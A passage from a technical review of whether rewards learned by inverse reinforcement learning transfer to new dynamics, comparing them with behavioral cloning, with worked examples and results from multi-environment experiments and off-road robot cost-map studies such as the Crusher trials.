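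These results show that copying the expert's motion can fail when gravity changes, but they don't compare a cloned policy with a new policy trained on a recovered reward under the altered gravity, friction or mass. Work from 2026 often assumes that cloning will fail. For instance, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloned policy as "tied to its training dynamics", although its experiments, in random environments, do include imitation baselines.

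Re-optimization also has a coverage problem. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that new dynamics lead an agent into different states, where the demonstrations may contain little evidence about the reward. A more erratic demonstrator visits more states than a nearly perfect one, but each of its choices reveals less about its preferences. Tran and colleagues address this by pooling demonstrations from many agents with different but related preferences, so that one agent's choices can provide evidence where another's are missing.

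Their method first fits the agents' policies with supervised learning, as BC does, then converts the fitted action probabilities into rewards. Munzer and colleagues' method has the same two stages. In both, a mistake in the cloned policy carries over into the reward, and the planner may then act on that mistake in states the cloned policy would never have reached.

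## How far can the dynamics move, and do demonstrations from several environments help?

If a reward may depend on the action in any way, demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee that the learned reward transfers exactly, even to environments with almost the same dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that such rewards can contain potential shaping that the demonstrations don't reveal. A learner can avoid this problem by considering only state-only rewards, or by collecting demonstrations of the same task under other dynamics. In an experiment by Villin and colleagues, rewards learned from ten environments transferred better than a policy cloned in one, but rewards learned from one environment transferred worse than the cloned policy.

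### What a second environment adds

In the two-action example, the demonstrator chose L, which led to the goal G, 73% of the time, and otherwise R, which led to the dead end B. Let l and r be the rewards for the two actions, and g and b the rewards on the final step in G and B. The 73% implies that L's total is 1 higher than R's:

(l + g) − (r + b) = 1.

This equation can't distinguish a taste for L (l − r = 1) from a wish to reach G (g − b = 1). Suppose an engineer swaps the controls and records the same demonstrator again. Someone who wants to reach G now chooses R 73% of the time, so

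(l + b) − (r + g) = −1.

Adding the two equations gives l = r, so the demonstrator is indifferent between the actions. Subtracting them gives g − b = 1, so the demonstrator values G more than B.

In a larger environment, a false reward that fits both sets of demonstrations must differ from the true one by shaping in each environment. That requires two potentials, Φ and Ψ, with

γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = γE₂[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s)

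for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when only constant potentials satisfy this equation.

With 20 states and five actions, a reward table has 100 entries. In each environment, shaping can alter the table in 20 independent directions without affecting the demonstrator's behavior. Adding the same constant to every entry is one of these directions in every environment, so the 40 directions from two environments can span at most 39 dimensions. If they do span 39, adding a constant is the only change that leaves the demonstrator's behavior the same in both environments, and it doesn't affect behavior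 in a task that never ends. For |S| states, their condition requires the directions to span 2|S| − 1 dimensions.

### When two environments are nearly alike

The counting condition assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with a finite number of demonstrations, the learner can infer a useless reward even when two environments satisfy the condition.

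Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the action. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by β. The condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, the demonstrator's choices hardly affect the next state, so they are almost random. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator in state 0 would choose action 1 about 50.2% of the time. If the reward in state 1 were −1 instead of 1, the rate would be about 49.8%. A learner would need around 50,000 recorded choices in state 0 to distinguish the two rewards with any confidence.

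The reversed reward does badly in a target environment where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1 for good. An agent that optimizes this reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, and its suboptimality is 4.81. (The main text of the paper misprints the target transitions. As printed, they would give a suboptimality of about 1.1.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that shaping can make without altering optimal behavior form a subspace of all possible reward tables, just as a plane through the origin is a subspace of three-dimensional space. Two such planes share a line, and the angle between them shows how close they are to coinciding. Principal angles extend this idea to more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between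 any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used.

The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant. The second angle, θ₂, is zero if the environments hide some other change in common, and small if a false reward nearly fits both. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, its suboptimality in any environment is at most

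ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the demonstrator's randomness and the size of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 90 times larger. The constants make it larger still. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a temperature of 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The bound is therefore useful for comparing pairs of environments, but not for predicting an actual loss.

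When all the demonstrations come from one environment, the largest angle between source and target, θ_max, limits how far the dynamics can move. The bound on suboptimality is then

2 max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max} / η,

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but have no effect on the term with the angle.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound this angle by the size of the change in the transition probabilities. With 20 states, five actions and γ = 0.9, sin θ_max is at most 18 times the spectral norm of the change. A sine never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once the norm passes about 0.056. Redirecting one deterministic transition, as a moved wall might, produces a change with a norm of about 1.4. The bound is therefore useful for a slight change in friction or wind, but for a moved wall one would have to compute the angle itself.

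The theory was tested in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. A reward was learned from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then re-optimized in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with still air and shifted controls. A stronger wind made the two training environments more different and increased θ₂. As the theory predicts, the recovered reward then came closer to the true one, and the policies trained on it were closer to optimal in both new environments.

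### Ten environments and a thousand tests

Villin and colleagues compared training on several environments with training on one, and reward learning with cloning. They built random environments with 20 states and five actions. For each of 20 random seeds, they assembled ten deterministic training environments. They drew the true reward for each state-action pair at random and gave each method 100 expert trajectories of 100 steps. They then tested each method in 1,000 new stochastic environments and recorded its suboptimality in the worst one.

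There were two kinds of training set. The uniformly diverse sets were meant to make every pair of environments about equally different. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some environments were much more isolated than others.

One group of methods learned a reward from several environments. The simplest, round-robin, cycled through all ten environments. Active selection chose the environment expected to provide the most new information. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) proposed environment design, which chose environments where the current reward estimate was expected to perform worst.

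Other methods used a single training environment picked at random. RIME, an imitation method from *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* by Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), learned from experts in several environments with different dynamics. It produces one policy, which runs unchanged in every environment.

The table gives the worst-case suboptimality multiplied by 100, averaged over the seeds. Standard errors are at most 0.42.

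| Method | Training environments | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active selection | Chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active selection after a warm-up | Chosen from ten | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, environment design | Chosen from ten | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, round-robin | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| BC | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
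| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With uniformly diverse sets, spreading the same 100 demonstrations over ten environments cut IRL's loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Imitation also improved, with a loss of 4.91 for RIME against 15.05 for BC. That is about 85% of the improvement from BC to round-robin IRL. RIME and BC differ in other ways too, so this percentage is only a rough guide, but diverse demonstrations evidently help imitation as well as IRL.

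The arbitrarily diverse sets were harder. RIME did worse than BC there, and round-robin IRL was only slightly better than BC (19.59 versus 20.01, where lower is better). Demonstrations from several environments gave IRL a clear advantage only when the learner chose among the environments.

All these losses are small compared with the returns. If Villin and colleagues scaled the rewards to the largest size they allowed, the average entry in the reward table was about 0.09, and an agent acting at random would collect almost 9 over 100 steps. The losses of BC and single-environment IRL are between 0.15 and 0.25, or roughly 2% to 3% of that return. Even in the worst of 1,000 environments, the cloned policy remained fairly good.

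The angles between the training environments did not predict the results. For the uniformly diverse sets, the search for suitable environments targeted a second angle of 45° but reached an average of 0.03 radians, or about 2°. For the arbitrarily diverse sets, it targeted 60° and reached about 33°. The two-environment bound implies that pairs from the arbitrarily diverse sets should determine the reward better, yet IRL transferred much better from the uniformly diverse sets. A likely reason is that ten environments together can rule out false rewards that no single pair can rule out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour caution that their bound may be loose for more than two demonstrators.

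Villin and colleagues also tried sets of equivalent environments, and all the methods then performed similarly. This is weak evidence that cloning still works when the dynamics change, because the dynamics probably did not differ between these environments. They searched for a set in which every angle was zero, starting from ten copies of one environment. The copies already met that requirement, so the search did not have to replace them.

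### Why did cloning beat IRL from one environment?

With one training environment, BC did better than IRL on both kinds of set, partly because the two methods learn much the same thing from the demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when every action has one certain outcome, the type of IRL that Villin and colleagues used makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, as BC does. Unlike BC, IRL considers only policies that some reward would produce. That restriction is mild here, because the reward table has 100 free entries and a policy for 20 states and five actions has only 80 free probabilities.

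They also prove that fitting a policy π by BC is equivalent to running this type of IRL with rewards of the form log π, multiplied by the temperature. Re-optimizing log π only reproduces π, so BC can be seen as IRL that always picks log π from among the rewards that fit. The IRL method of Villin and colleagues instead starts from a reward of zero and removes from every update the directions about which the demonstrations contain no information. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either choice of reward.

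Log π may have done better because it discourages planning. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the agent never travels toward a state because of a falsely high reward. With the other reward the agent can make this mistake, and it has time to repeat it in a trial of 100 steps.

The true rewards were also dense, which favored BC: Piot and colleagues found that BC outperformed IRL with rewards of this kind. State-only rewards might have reversed the ranking, as they did in Piot and colleagues' experiment, but Villin and colleagues gave every method state-action features.

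GAIL's scores are harder to interpret. Villin and colleagues describe only BC and RIME as running one policy everywhere, which implies that they re-optimized a reward from GAIL in each test environment. They don't specify which reward in the main text or the appendices. If they used the final classifier's output, the poor scores are unsurprising, since that output becomes constant as GAIL succeeds. In that case, the scores would not show how well GAIL's own policy transfers.

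### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

A learner with demonstrations from only one environment needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit them. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose using the centroid, or average, of a bounded set of such rewards.

The tiled room shows how much this average depends on the bounds. The weights for bare floor (w_b) and rug (w_r) fit the original demonstrations whenever the detour is worth 4 more than the straight path, that is, whenever

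5w_b − 3w_r = 4.

If each weight can range from −4 to 4, the weights that fit average +0.8 and 0, which are the false weights that sent the robot around the new wall. If the learner is restricted to weights between −4 and 0, because no tile gives a positive reward, the averages are about −0.8 and −2.7. With these weights, the robot correctly crosses the rug once the detour reaches fourteen tiles.

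An average is a reasonable choice when there is no other information, but here it gives the right answer only because of what the learner already knew about the owner. Demonstrations made after the wall went up would provide that information directly. They would show that the fourteen-tile detour is now worth 2 less than the straight path, so

11w_b − 3w_r = −2.

Together, the two equations give the true weights, −1 and −3.

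### Choosing which environments to demonstrate in

Demonstrations from a new environment help only if they distinguish between rewards that fit the earlier demonstrations equally well. In the two-action example, more demonstrations with the original controls could never show whether the demonstrator preferred L or wanted to reach G.

The active rule of Villin and colleagues applies the same reasoning to larger problems. For each environment, it computes how much a small change in each direction of the reward would alter the optimal policy. Directions with a large effect are easy to estimate from demonstrations in that environment, while those with no effect can't be estimated from them. The rule then chooses the environment where the next demonstration would add the most to the information already gathered.

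Villin and colleagues prove that, for this rule, the suboptimality in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be inferred from any of the training environments. Reducing this second part requires adding a different training environment, because more demonstrations in the existing ones don't help.

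The guarantee assumes a warm-up in which the learner first cycles through every environment, because an early reward estimate may be too poor to guide the selection. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, however, using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up raised the loss in the training environments by about 15%, and using all of them, which amounts to round-robin, roughly tripled it. The active rule concentrated on environments that were informative about many others, plus the most isolated one.

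They also tested the active selection rule on 49-cell mazes with three goals of different value, where the agent could earn a reward by waiting at a goal. Each set contained 100 mazes with the same goals and different walls. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the suboptimality that round-robin reached with 100. It also did better than round-robin and environment design on smaller sets of five and 20 mazes. Villin and colleagues measured the loss on the training mazes, so the results are evidence of how fast the method learns, not of how well it transfers to a new maze.

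The rule often chose mazes in which the walls cut off every goal. A demonstrator in an open area with no reachable goal moves at random, which shows that every cell within reach has the same reward. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal, so the learner finds out little about the rewards in cells off the route.

According to Villin and colleagues, Buening and colleagues had found that rewards learned in adaptively designed environments transferred better, and took fewer demonstrations to learn, than rewards learned in randomly chosen ones. In the random environments above, however, environment design had a clear advantage over round-robin only on the arbitrarily diverse sets. It also takes more computation than the active rule, which reuses policies that IRL has already computed. Before each choice, environment design must solve a number of RL problems proportional to the number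 of candidate environments times the number of rounds so far.

Both approaches require an environment that is easy to change. A robotics laboratory can vary an object's friction or starting position, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. Researchers who have only recordings of taxi drivers cannot have those drivers repeat the same trips in another city.

### New combinations of body and goal

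The environments so far were small enough for exact planning. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) used simulated robots, including an ant with disabled legs, and trained on several environments. They varied both the dynamics and the goal, which was mostly a direction or speed of movement. The target combined a body and a goal that had each appeared in training, but never together. For example, the training data might include one half-cheetah running forward on its front leg and another walking forward on its back leg, while the target was to walk forward on the front leg.

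The method trains two neural networks that each turn a state into a short list of numbers. One list is meant to describe the dynamics and the other the goal. Training gives similar dynamics lists to states from the same body at the same stage of the task, even if the goals differ, and similar goal lists to states with the same goal at the same stage, even if the bodies differ. The reward for a state in the target environment is the sum of its similarity to the average expert state with the same body and its similarity to the average expert state with the same goal.

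On four simulated robots, policies trained with this reward reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return in the new combinations. An ablation that used one network for both factors reached only 27% on the ant. When the body changed but the goal did not, an earlier method, TraIRL, did about as well, at 96% to 98%.

These scores depend on data from the target environment. Gui and colleagues gave the learner 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in each target. On the half-cheetah, the learner's return was 95% of the expert's with 20% of the states, 53% with 10%, 27% with 5% and 4% with none. The learner also trained policies in the target while it was still learning the reward, so the experiment, unlike the disabled-ant test of AIRL, doesn't test whether a finished reward transfers to a new environment.

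There is also little evidence that the reward itself was essential. Successor feature matching, which imitates the expert's states without learning an explicit reward, reached 88% to 90% with the same help. An adapted version of RIME reached 76% to 88%. BC could not be used because the demonstrations contained states but no actions.

The advantage was larger in a simulated care task, where a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar in one of ten positions. In new combinations of pillar position and task, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for successor feature matching. Their returns were closer, at 70% and 61% of the expert's.

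### Does it help to learn with the target in view?

A learner may have plenty of data about how the target environment behaves but no demonstrations there. For example, a hospital may have many records of how patients respond to treatment but few examples of expert care. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines whether such data can improve the reward recovered from the source environment. It removes the shaping ambiguity as economists usually do, by fixing the reward of one action in every state, so only estimation error remains.

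The usual modular approach estimates the reward from the source data, treats the estimate as final, and plans in the target. If the estimation stops slightly short of a solution, the error carries over into the target reward. The paper's coupled approach solves the source and target equations together, which in effect adds a correction to the target equation. If the source solution is off by δ, the recovered reward is off by a linear function of δ. The imbalance in the source equation also depends on δ, so it can be used to work out that error and subtract it. This cancels the first-order effect of an imperfect source solution, but not errors from having too little data about the source transitions.

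The paper tests both approaches in a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its clinical transitions, discount factor and degree of randomness in the policy. The learners had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. With the least random target policy, coupling cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of patient states from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret, which measures how far the resulting treatment policy falls short of the optimal one, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. With more random target policies, regret fell by only about 4% and 1%.

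Much better value estimates can make little difference because an error that raises the value of every treatment equally for a patient doesn't change which treatment is chosen. The main comparison doesn't include a cloned policy, so it is unclear whether either approach did better than copying the source policy would have.

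## Do cost maps learned from demonstrations carry over to unseen terrain?

Learned cost maps have worked on new terrain when the vehicle stayed the same and the terrain resembled that in the demonstrations. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, report that the off-road vehicle Crusher drove nearly 40 km with a cost function learned from about 3 km of human driving. It needed about as many safety stops as it did with a cost function that engineers had tuned for more than three years. Most tests of this kind compare the learned cost function with a hand-designed one, so they provide little evidence about behavioral cloning. The only comparison with a cloned policy dates from 2006, and that policy did badly even on its training data.

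An off-road cost map divides the ground into a grid. A cost function assigns each cell a cost based on features such as slope, color and vegetation height, which come from the robot's sensors or a satellite image.

This suits reward transfer because the same function applies at a new site. The map of that site shows which cells adjoin and where the slopes and trees are, which is most of the information about the new dynamics that the planner needs to compute a path directly. In the unseen houses, by contrast, the recovered reward lost its advantage over cloning when the robot had to discover the layout by trial and error.

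Each demonstrated path also crosses different ground, so the learner in effect has many training environments and must fit one cost function to the driver's choices in all of them.

Silver and colleagues explain why engineers can't avoid learning costs off-road by marking each cell as passable or blocked. Ditches, bushes and steep slopes are neither clearly safe nor clearly impassable, so a robot with only those two categories drives either recklessly or timidly. The researchers add that people drive well on such ground but are poor at explaining their preferences.

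### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, start from the idea that the demonstrated path should cost less than any other path between the same two points. They require it to win by a margin, because otherwise a cost of zero everywhere would do. The margin is larger for paths that differ more from the demonstration. In the simplest version,

cost(other path) − cost(demonstrated path) ≥ number of cells on the other path that the demonstrator did not visit.

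The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features. The method selects the smallest weights that meet the requirement, but it allows some violations at a penalty because human demonstrations are imperfect.

Nobody could check every path, but it is enough to check the one that comes closest to breaking the rule. The algorithm finds that path and corrects the weights, over and over:

1. Compute the cost of every cell from the current weights.
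2. Subtract 1 from the cost of every cell the demonstrator did not visit.
3. Find the cheapest path on this altered map with a fast planner such as A*.
4. Compare the features of the two paths. Raise the weight of any feature that the planned path contains more of, and lower the weight of any that the demonstrated path contains more of.
5. Shrink all the weights slightly, and correct any that give a cell a cost of zero or less, which A* cannot handle.

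Step 2 artificially lowers the cost of straying from the demonstration. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest cost, then on the unaltered map its cost is lower than any other path's by at least the full margin.

Maximum-entropy IRL also adjusts its weights by comparing features, but it averages over all the learner's paths, whereas this method uses only the lowest-cost path. Ratliff and colleagues aim only for the planner to reproduce the demonstrated behavior, and they take no position on whether the demonstrator has a true reward.

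The tiled room shows what the margin does and doesn't settle. The demonstrator took the detour over eight bare tiles instead of the straight path over three bare and three rug tiles. If the paths share no tiles, the straight path must cost at least 6 more. With b as the cost of a bare tile and r as the cost of a rug tile, this means

3r − 5b ≥ 6.

The smallest nonnegative costs that satisfy this requirement are b = 0 and r = 2. They reproduce the detour but, like the false weights earlier, would also send the robot around the wall if the detour grew to fourteen tiles. A second demonstration, made with the new wall in place, adds the requirement 11b − 3r ≥ 14. The smallest costs are then b ≈ 3.3 and r ≈ 7.6. With these costs, the planner chooses the right route on both maps, even though a rug tile costs 2.3 times as much as a bare one and the true ratio is 3.

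### Held-out regions and a cloned policy

Ratliff and colleagues first tested the method on a satellite image. The features were five classes of color, plus smoothed versions that described each cell's surroundings. They trained the learner on a single demonstrated path in one region and planned in another. When the demonstrated path followed a road, the planner kept to the roads in the held-out region, and when the path stayed hidden among trees, the planner kept to the trees. Since only the demonstration had changed, the difference must come from the learned costs. However, the evidence consists only of pictures, with no success rate.

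The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter. In the held-out region, the planned paths often matched the desired ones. Where they didn't, they still used roads and avoided buildings and grass.

This experiment also included a cloned policy, a classifier that predicted which neighboring cell the demonstrator would enter next. It received the same local features as maximum margin planning, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched even the training data poorly. Ratliff and colleagues report that its loss in the held-out region was "much larger" than that of maximum margin planning, but they give no figure.

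Even at 85% accuracy, the chance of twenty correct moves in a row is only about 4% if the errors are independent. The result is therefore good evidence that copying single moves is a poor way to follow a long route, but the new terrain may have contributed little to the failure. As in the unseen houses, the comparison was also uneven, because the classifier was given only nearby features, while A* was given the whole map. Ratliff and colleagues report that they found it hard to design good features for the classifier. A modern network given the whole map might do much better.

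In another alternative, a trainer labeled regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the paths planned on them were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning, so a cost map has to be judged by the paths it produces.

### The Crusher trials

Crusher could climb steep slopes and drive over boulders and through dense vegetation. According to *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010), its task was to drive from one point to another safely and as fast as possible, through waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart. It used one cost function for satellite and aerial data and another for data from its own cameras and laser sensors.

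Silver and colleagues learned both with LEARCH, an extension of maximum margin planning to nonlinear costs. In each round, LEARCH fits a small model that predicts from a cell's features whether its cost should go up or down, rather than adjusting one weight per feature. It then multiplies the current costs by the exponential of the model's output, which keeps them positive.

For the overhead maps, an expert drew example paths on the image. Crusher drove more than 600 km with these maps in sponsor-monitored trials at sites across the United States. That distance shows that the maps were useful, but it doesn't measure transfer between sites. Silver and colleagues say they spent an hour or two drawing example paths to prepare for a test, which suggests that they usually learned a new map for each site.

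In two field comparisons, the Crusher robot drove the same course with a learned overhead cost map and with an engineered one. Its onboard system, which still used a hand-tuned cost, scored the ground the robot crossed.

| Course | Overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
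| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2% to 3% farther, but its cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. The much lower peak costs suggest that it also avoided the worst spots.

The onboard cost function is a better test of new terrain. Over several months, three operators drove Crusher by remote control in various places and weather conditions, recording about 3 km of demonstrations. Silver and colleagues then compared three learned cost functions with the engineered one, testing each on 295 stretches between waypoints. Those stretches totaled nearly 40 km for each cost function, so most of the ground must have been absent from the demonstrations. The number of stops below is calculated from the published rate per stretch.

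| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 8 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 9 |

The last version drove faster than the engineered one, backed up less, and put less strain on the motors and suspension. The difference between eight stops and nine is not statistically significant, but with so few stops the test could easily have missed a modest difference in safety. Collecting the training data took a few hours of driving, while the engineers had made 145 structural changes to their cost function and more than 300 changes to its parameters.

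The stops doubled in the second row because Crusher's global planner ignored the vehicle's turning limits, while the local planner, which steered the vehicle, accounted for them. Suppose ordinary ground costs 1 per cell, and a path that can turn freely gets around a rock by crossing one extra cell. A cost of 3 for the rock is then enough to reproduce the driver's detour. But a vehicle that needs a wide turn might have to cross five extra cells, so at the same cost it would drive over the rock. Although the learned cost was computed from the ground alone, it still depended on the source dynamics, because it was right only for the motions used during learning.

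Imprecise human demonstrations also distorted the learned costs. If a driver crosses uniform grass by a route slightly longer than the shortest one, no positive cost for grass makes that route optimal, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost. In one example, demonstrations that passed slightly too close to trees left the cost of trees at about a third of what it should have been. Silver and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the algorithm choose the lowest-cost path within a narrow corridor around each demonstration, and by giving increases and decreases in cost equal total weight. Both changes improved predictions of demonstrations withheld from training.

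### Deep cost maps in a city

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) replaced engineered features with a neural network and used far more data. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart on walkways and cycle paths in Milton Keynes, England. The dataset has more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each, extracted from over 120 km of driving.

The network received the average height, variation in height and visibility of each 25 cm cell in a 25 m square, computed from laser scans. Maximum-entropy IRL trained it to produce costs that explained the drivers' paths. The baseline was the hand-designed cost map the team used on its own vehicles, which treated large variations in height as obstacles and unseen cells as impassable.

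On test trajectories, paths sampled with the best network were an average distance of 0.200 from the human ones, compared with 0.284 for the hand-designed map. Wulfmeier and colleagues also used each map to classify trajectories as safe or unsafe, with thresholds set so that all of a set of artificial collisions were classified as unsafe. The learned map misclassified 21% of the trajectories that people had driven safely, and the hand-designed map misclassified 44%.

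The experiment by Wulfmeier and colleagues is weak evidence about unseen terrain because the training data probably covered most of the test locations. They randomly assigned 95% of the trajectories to training and 5% to testing, but many of the trajectories overlapped, and all came from one city. They also did not test a cloned policy.

They also examined a laser sensor whose pitch was wrong by about 1°, which made flat ground in front of the cart look like an obstacle. The hand-designed map rejected 97% of safe trajectories, while the learned one rejected 53%. The network could learn from the miscalibrated data that people drove over these false obstacles. The result shows that IRL can compensate for a constant fault in the training data, but it doesn't show that IRL can cope with a fault that appears later.

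### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, used about four hours of expert driving in a full-size off-road vehicle, roughly 80% of it at one site and 20% at another. They trained on about 60% of the first site and tested on the rest of it and on all of the second.

The network learns costs by maximum-entropy IRL. It also learns to predict the parts of the map that the sensors have not yet seen (map completion). Later recordings from the same drive provide the correct answers for this training. The table gives the distance between the planned path and the expert's, so lower is better.

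| Cost function | New regions of the first site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on costs and map completion together | 1.394 | 1.399 |
| Network applied to the completed map | 1.304 | 1.385 |
| Hand-designed formula, coefficients tuned by IRL | 1.455 | 1.397 |
| Small network without map completion | 1.525 | 1.496 |

None of the costs did drastically worse at the second site, but the best network's lead over the hand-designed formula shrank from 10% to 1%, and the jointly trained network's lead disappeared. The formula has only a few coefficients to learn, so it may have overfit the first site less, much as a simple reward may have helped AIRL on the disabled ant. The two sites may also differ in difficulty. Triest and colleagues give no error bars, so the small differences at the second site may be noise.

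Other recent work covers a wider geographic area. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) combines overhead data from 299 scenes, covering about 1,244 km², with 1,130 km of recorded vehicle tracks. In trials with a wheeled robot at a levee and an off-road site, the method's routes were within 5.5% of a human baseline in length. Length is an incomplete measure because a short route may cross bad ground. According to *Trailblazer* (2025), which also learns from overhead data and expert drives, overhead data are especially valuable when a vehicle visits a site for the first time.

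These comparisons don't include a cloned policy on the same held-out terrain either, so the case for IRL over cloning off-road still rests largely on the 2006 classifier and the general argument that a planner can look ahead.

### Terrain absent from the demonstrations

Triest and colleagues also drove a 1.4 km course in snow at their first site, with traffic cones that had not appeared in training. The jointly trained network had two collisions and planned a path straight through the cones. The hand-designed formula did not distinguish the cones well enough from tall vegetation and had one collision.

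Step 4 of maximum margin planning shows why such failures are likely. The algorithm changes a feature's weight only if the planned and demonstrated paths contain different amounts of that feature. If no training map contains a cone, a weight for "cone" that starts at zero stays at zero, so cones add nothing to a path's cost. A neural network will assign cones some cost, but the amount depends on which objects in the training maps they resemble.

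The algorithm can also learn from terrain that the driver avoided. If the planner's route crosses a pond that the driver went around, the algorithm raises the cost of water. The demonstrations don't need to include driving into a pond, as long as the map had one and the planner would have crossed it as a shortcut.

Wulfmeier and colleagues saw a related weakness. People mostly drove along the middle of paths, so the network learned detailed features for open ground and blurred the costs around obstacles. The researchers suggest adding artificial collision trajectories to the training data.

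Triest and colleagues instead had the network output a probability distribution over costs for each cell. The distribution is narrow for a familiar patch of trail and wide for a cone. The planner can then use the average of the highest costs in the distribution rather than the overall average, which raises the cost of uncertain cells. With this change, the vehicle drove around the cones with no collisions and one intervention. Its average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s because it avoided more objects. Each method appears to have been run only once, so the difference between two collisions and none could be luck.

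*Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) lets a person correct the costs at the site. The user supplies pairs of terrain images and says how strongly one is preferable to the other, and the model produces a cost map to match. This could cover terrain missing from the original demonstrations, but only if someone notices that it is missing before the robot reaches it.

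### A new vehicle changes the cost itself

The tests so far changed the layout of the terrain but not the vehicle. A ditch at a new site was as hard for Crusher to cross as a similar ditch at the old one, so the same cost still applied. The ditch should have a different cost for a smaller vehicle.

Suppose getting stuck is as bad as driving over 100 cells of ordinary ground. If Crusher has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a ditch, crossing it should add 1 to the route's cost. For a small robot with a 30% chance, crossing should add 30. If the detour adds 10, Crusher should cross and the small robot should go around. But a small robot using Crusher's cost map would cross.

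The owner's dislike of getting stuck is the same for both vehicles, but the cost map combines it with the chance of getting stuck, which depends on the vehicle's dynamics. A terrain cost can therefore be state-only and still be entangled with the dynamics. By contrast, the disabled ant's true reward remained valid because it was mainly about moving forward. A reward based on how easily four legs could cross each patch of ground would have become wrong when two legs stopped working.

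The learned costs can also depend on the vehicle's width. The hand-designed map in Milton Keynes extended every obstacle by the cart's radius, so an engineer could adapt it to a wider cart by changing one number. The learned network has no such number. It computes each cost from an area large enough to contain the cart, and it learns from people steering that cart. If it gives a low cost to a gap between two bollards, a wider vehicle may get stuck there.

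The doubled safety stops on Crusher are the closest these trials come to a test of a new vehicle, because the two planners allowed different motions. Evidence from different vehicles is thin. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) reports that a planner learned from 5 to 10 minutes of human driving moved from simulated to real vehicles with little manual adjustment, but those vehicles may have had similar abilities. Triest and colleagues call their method "robot-generic in principle" and say that experiments on other platforms are needed to confirm this. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) criticizes earlier cost maps for being static and not depending on the controller, the program that steers the vehicle.

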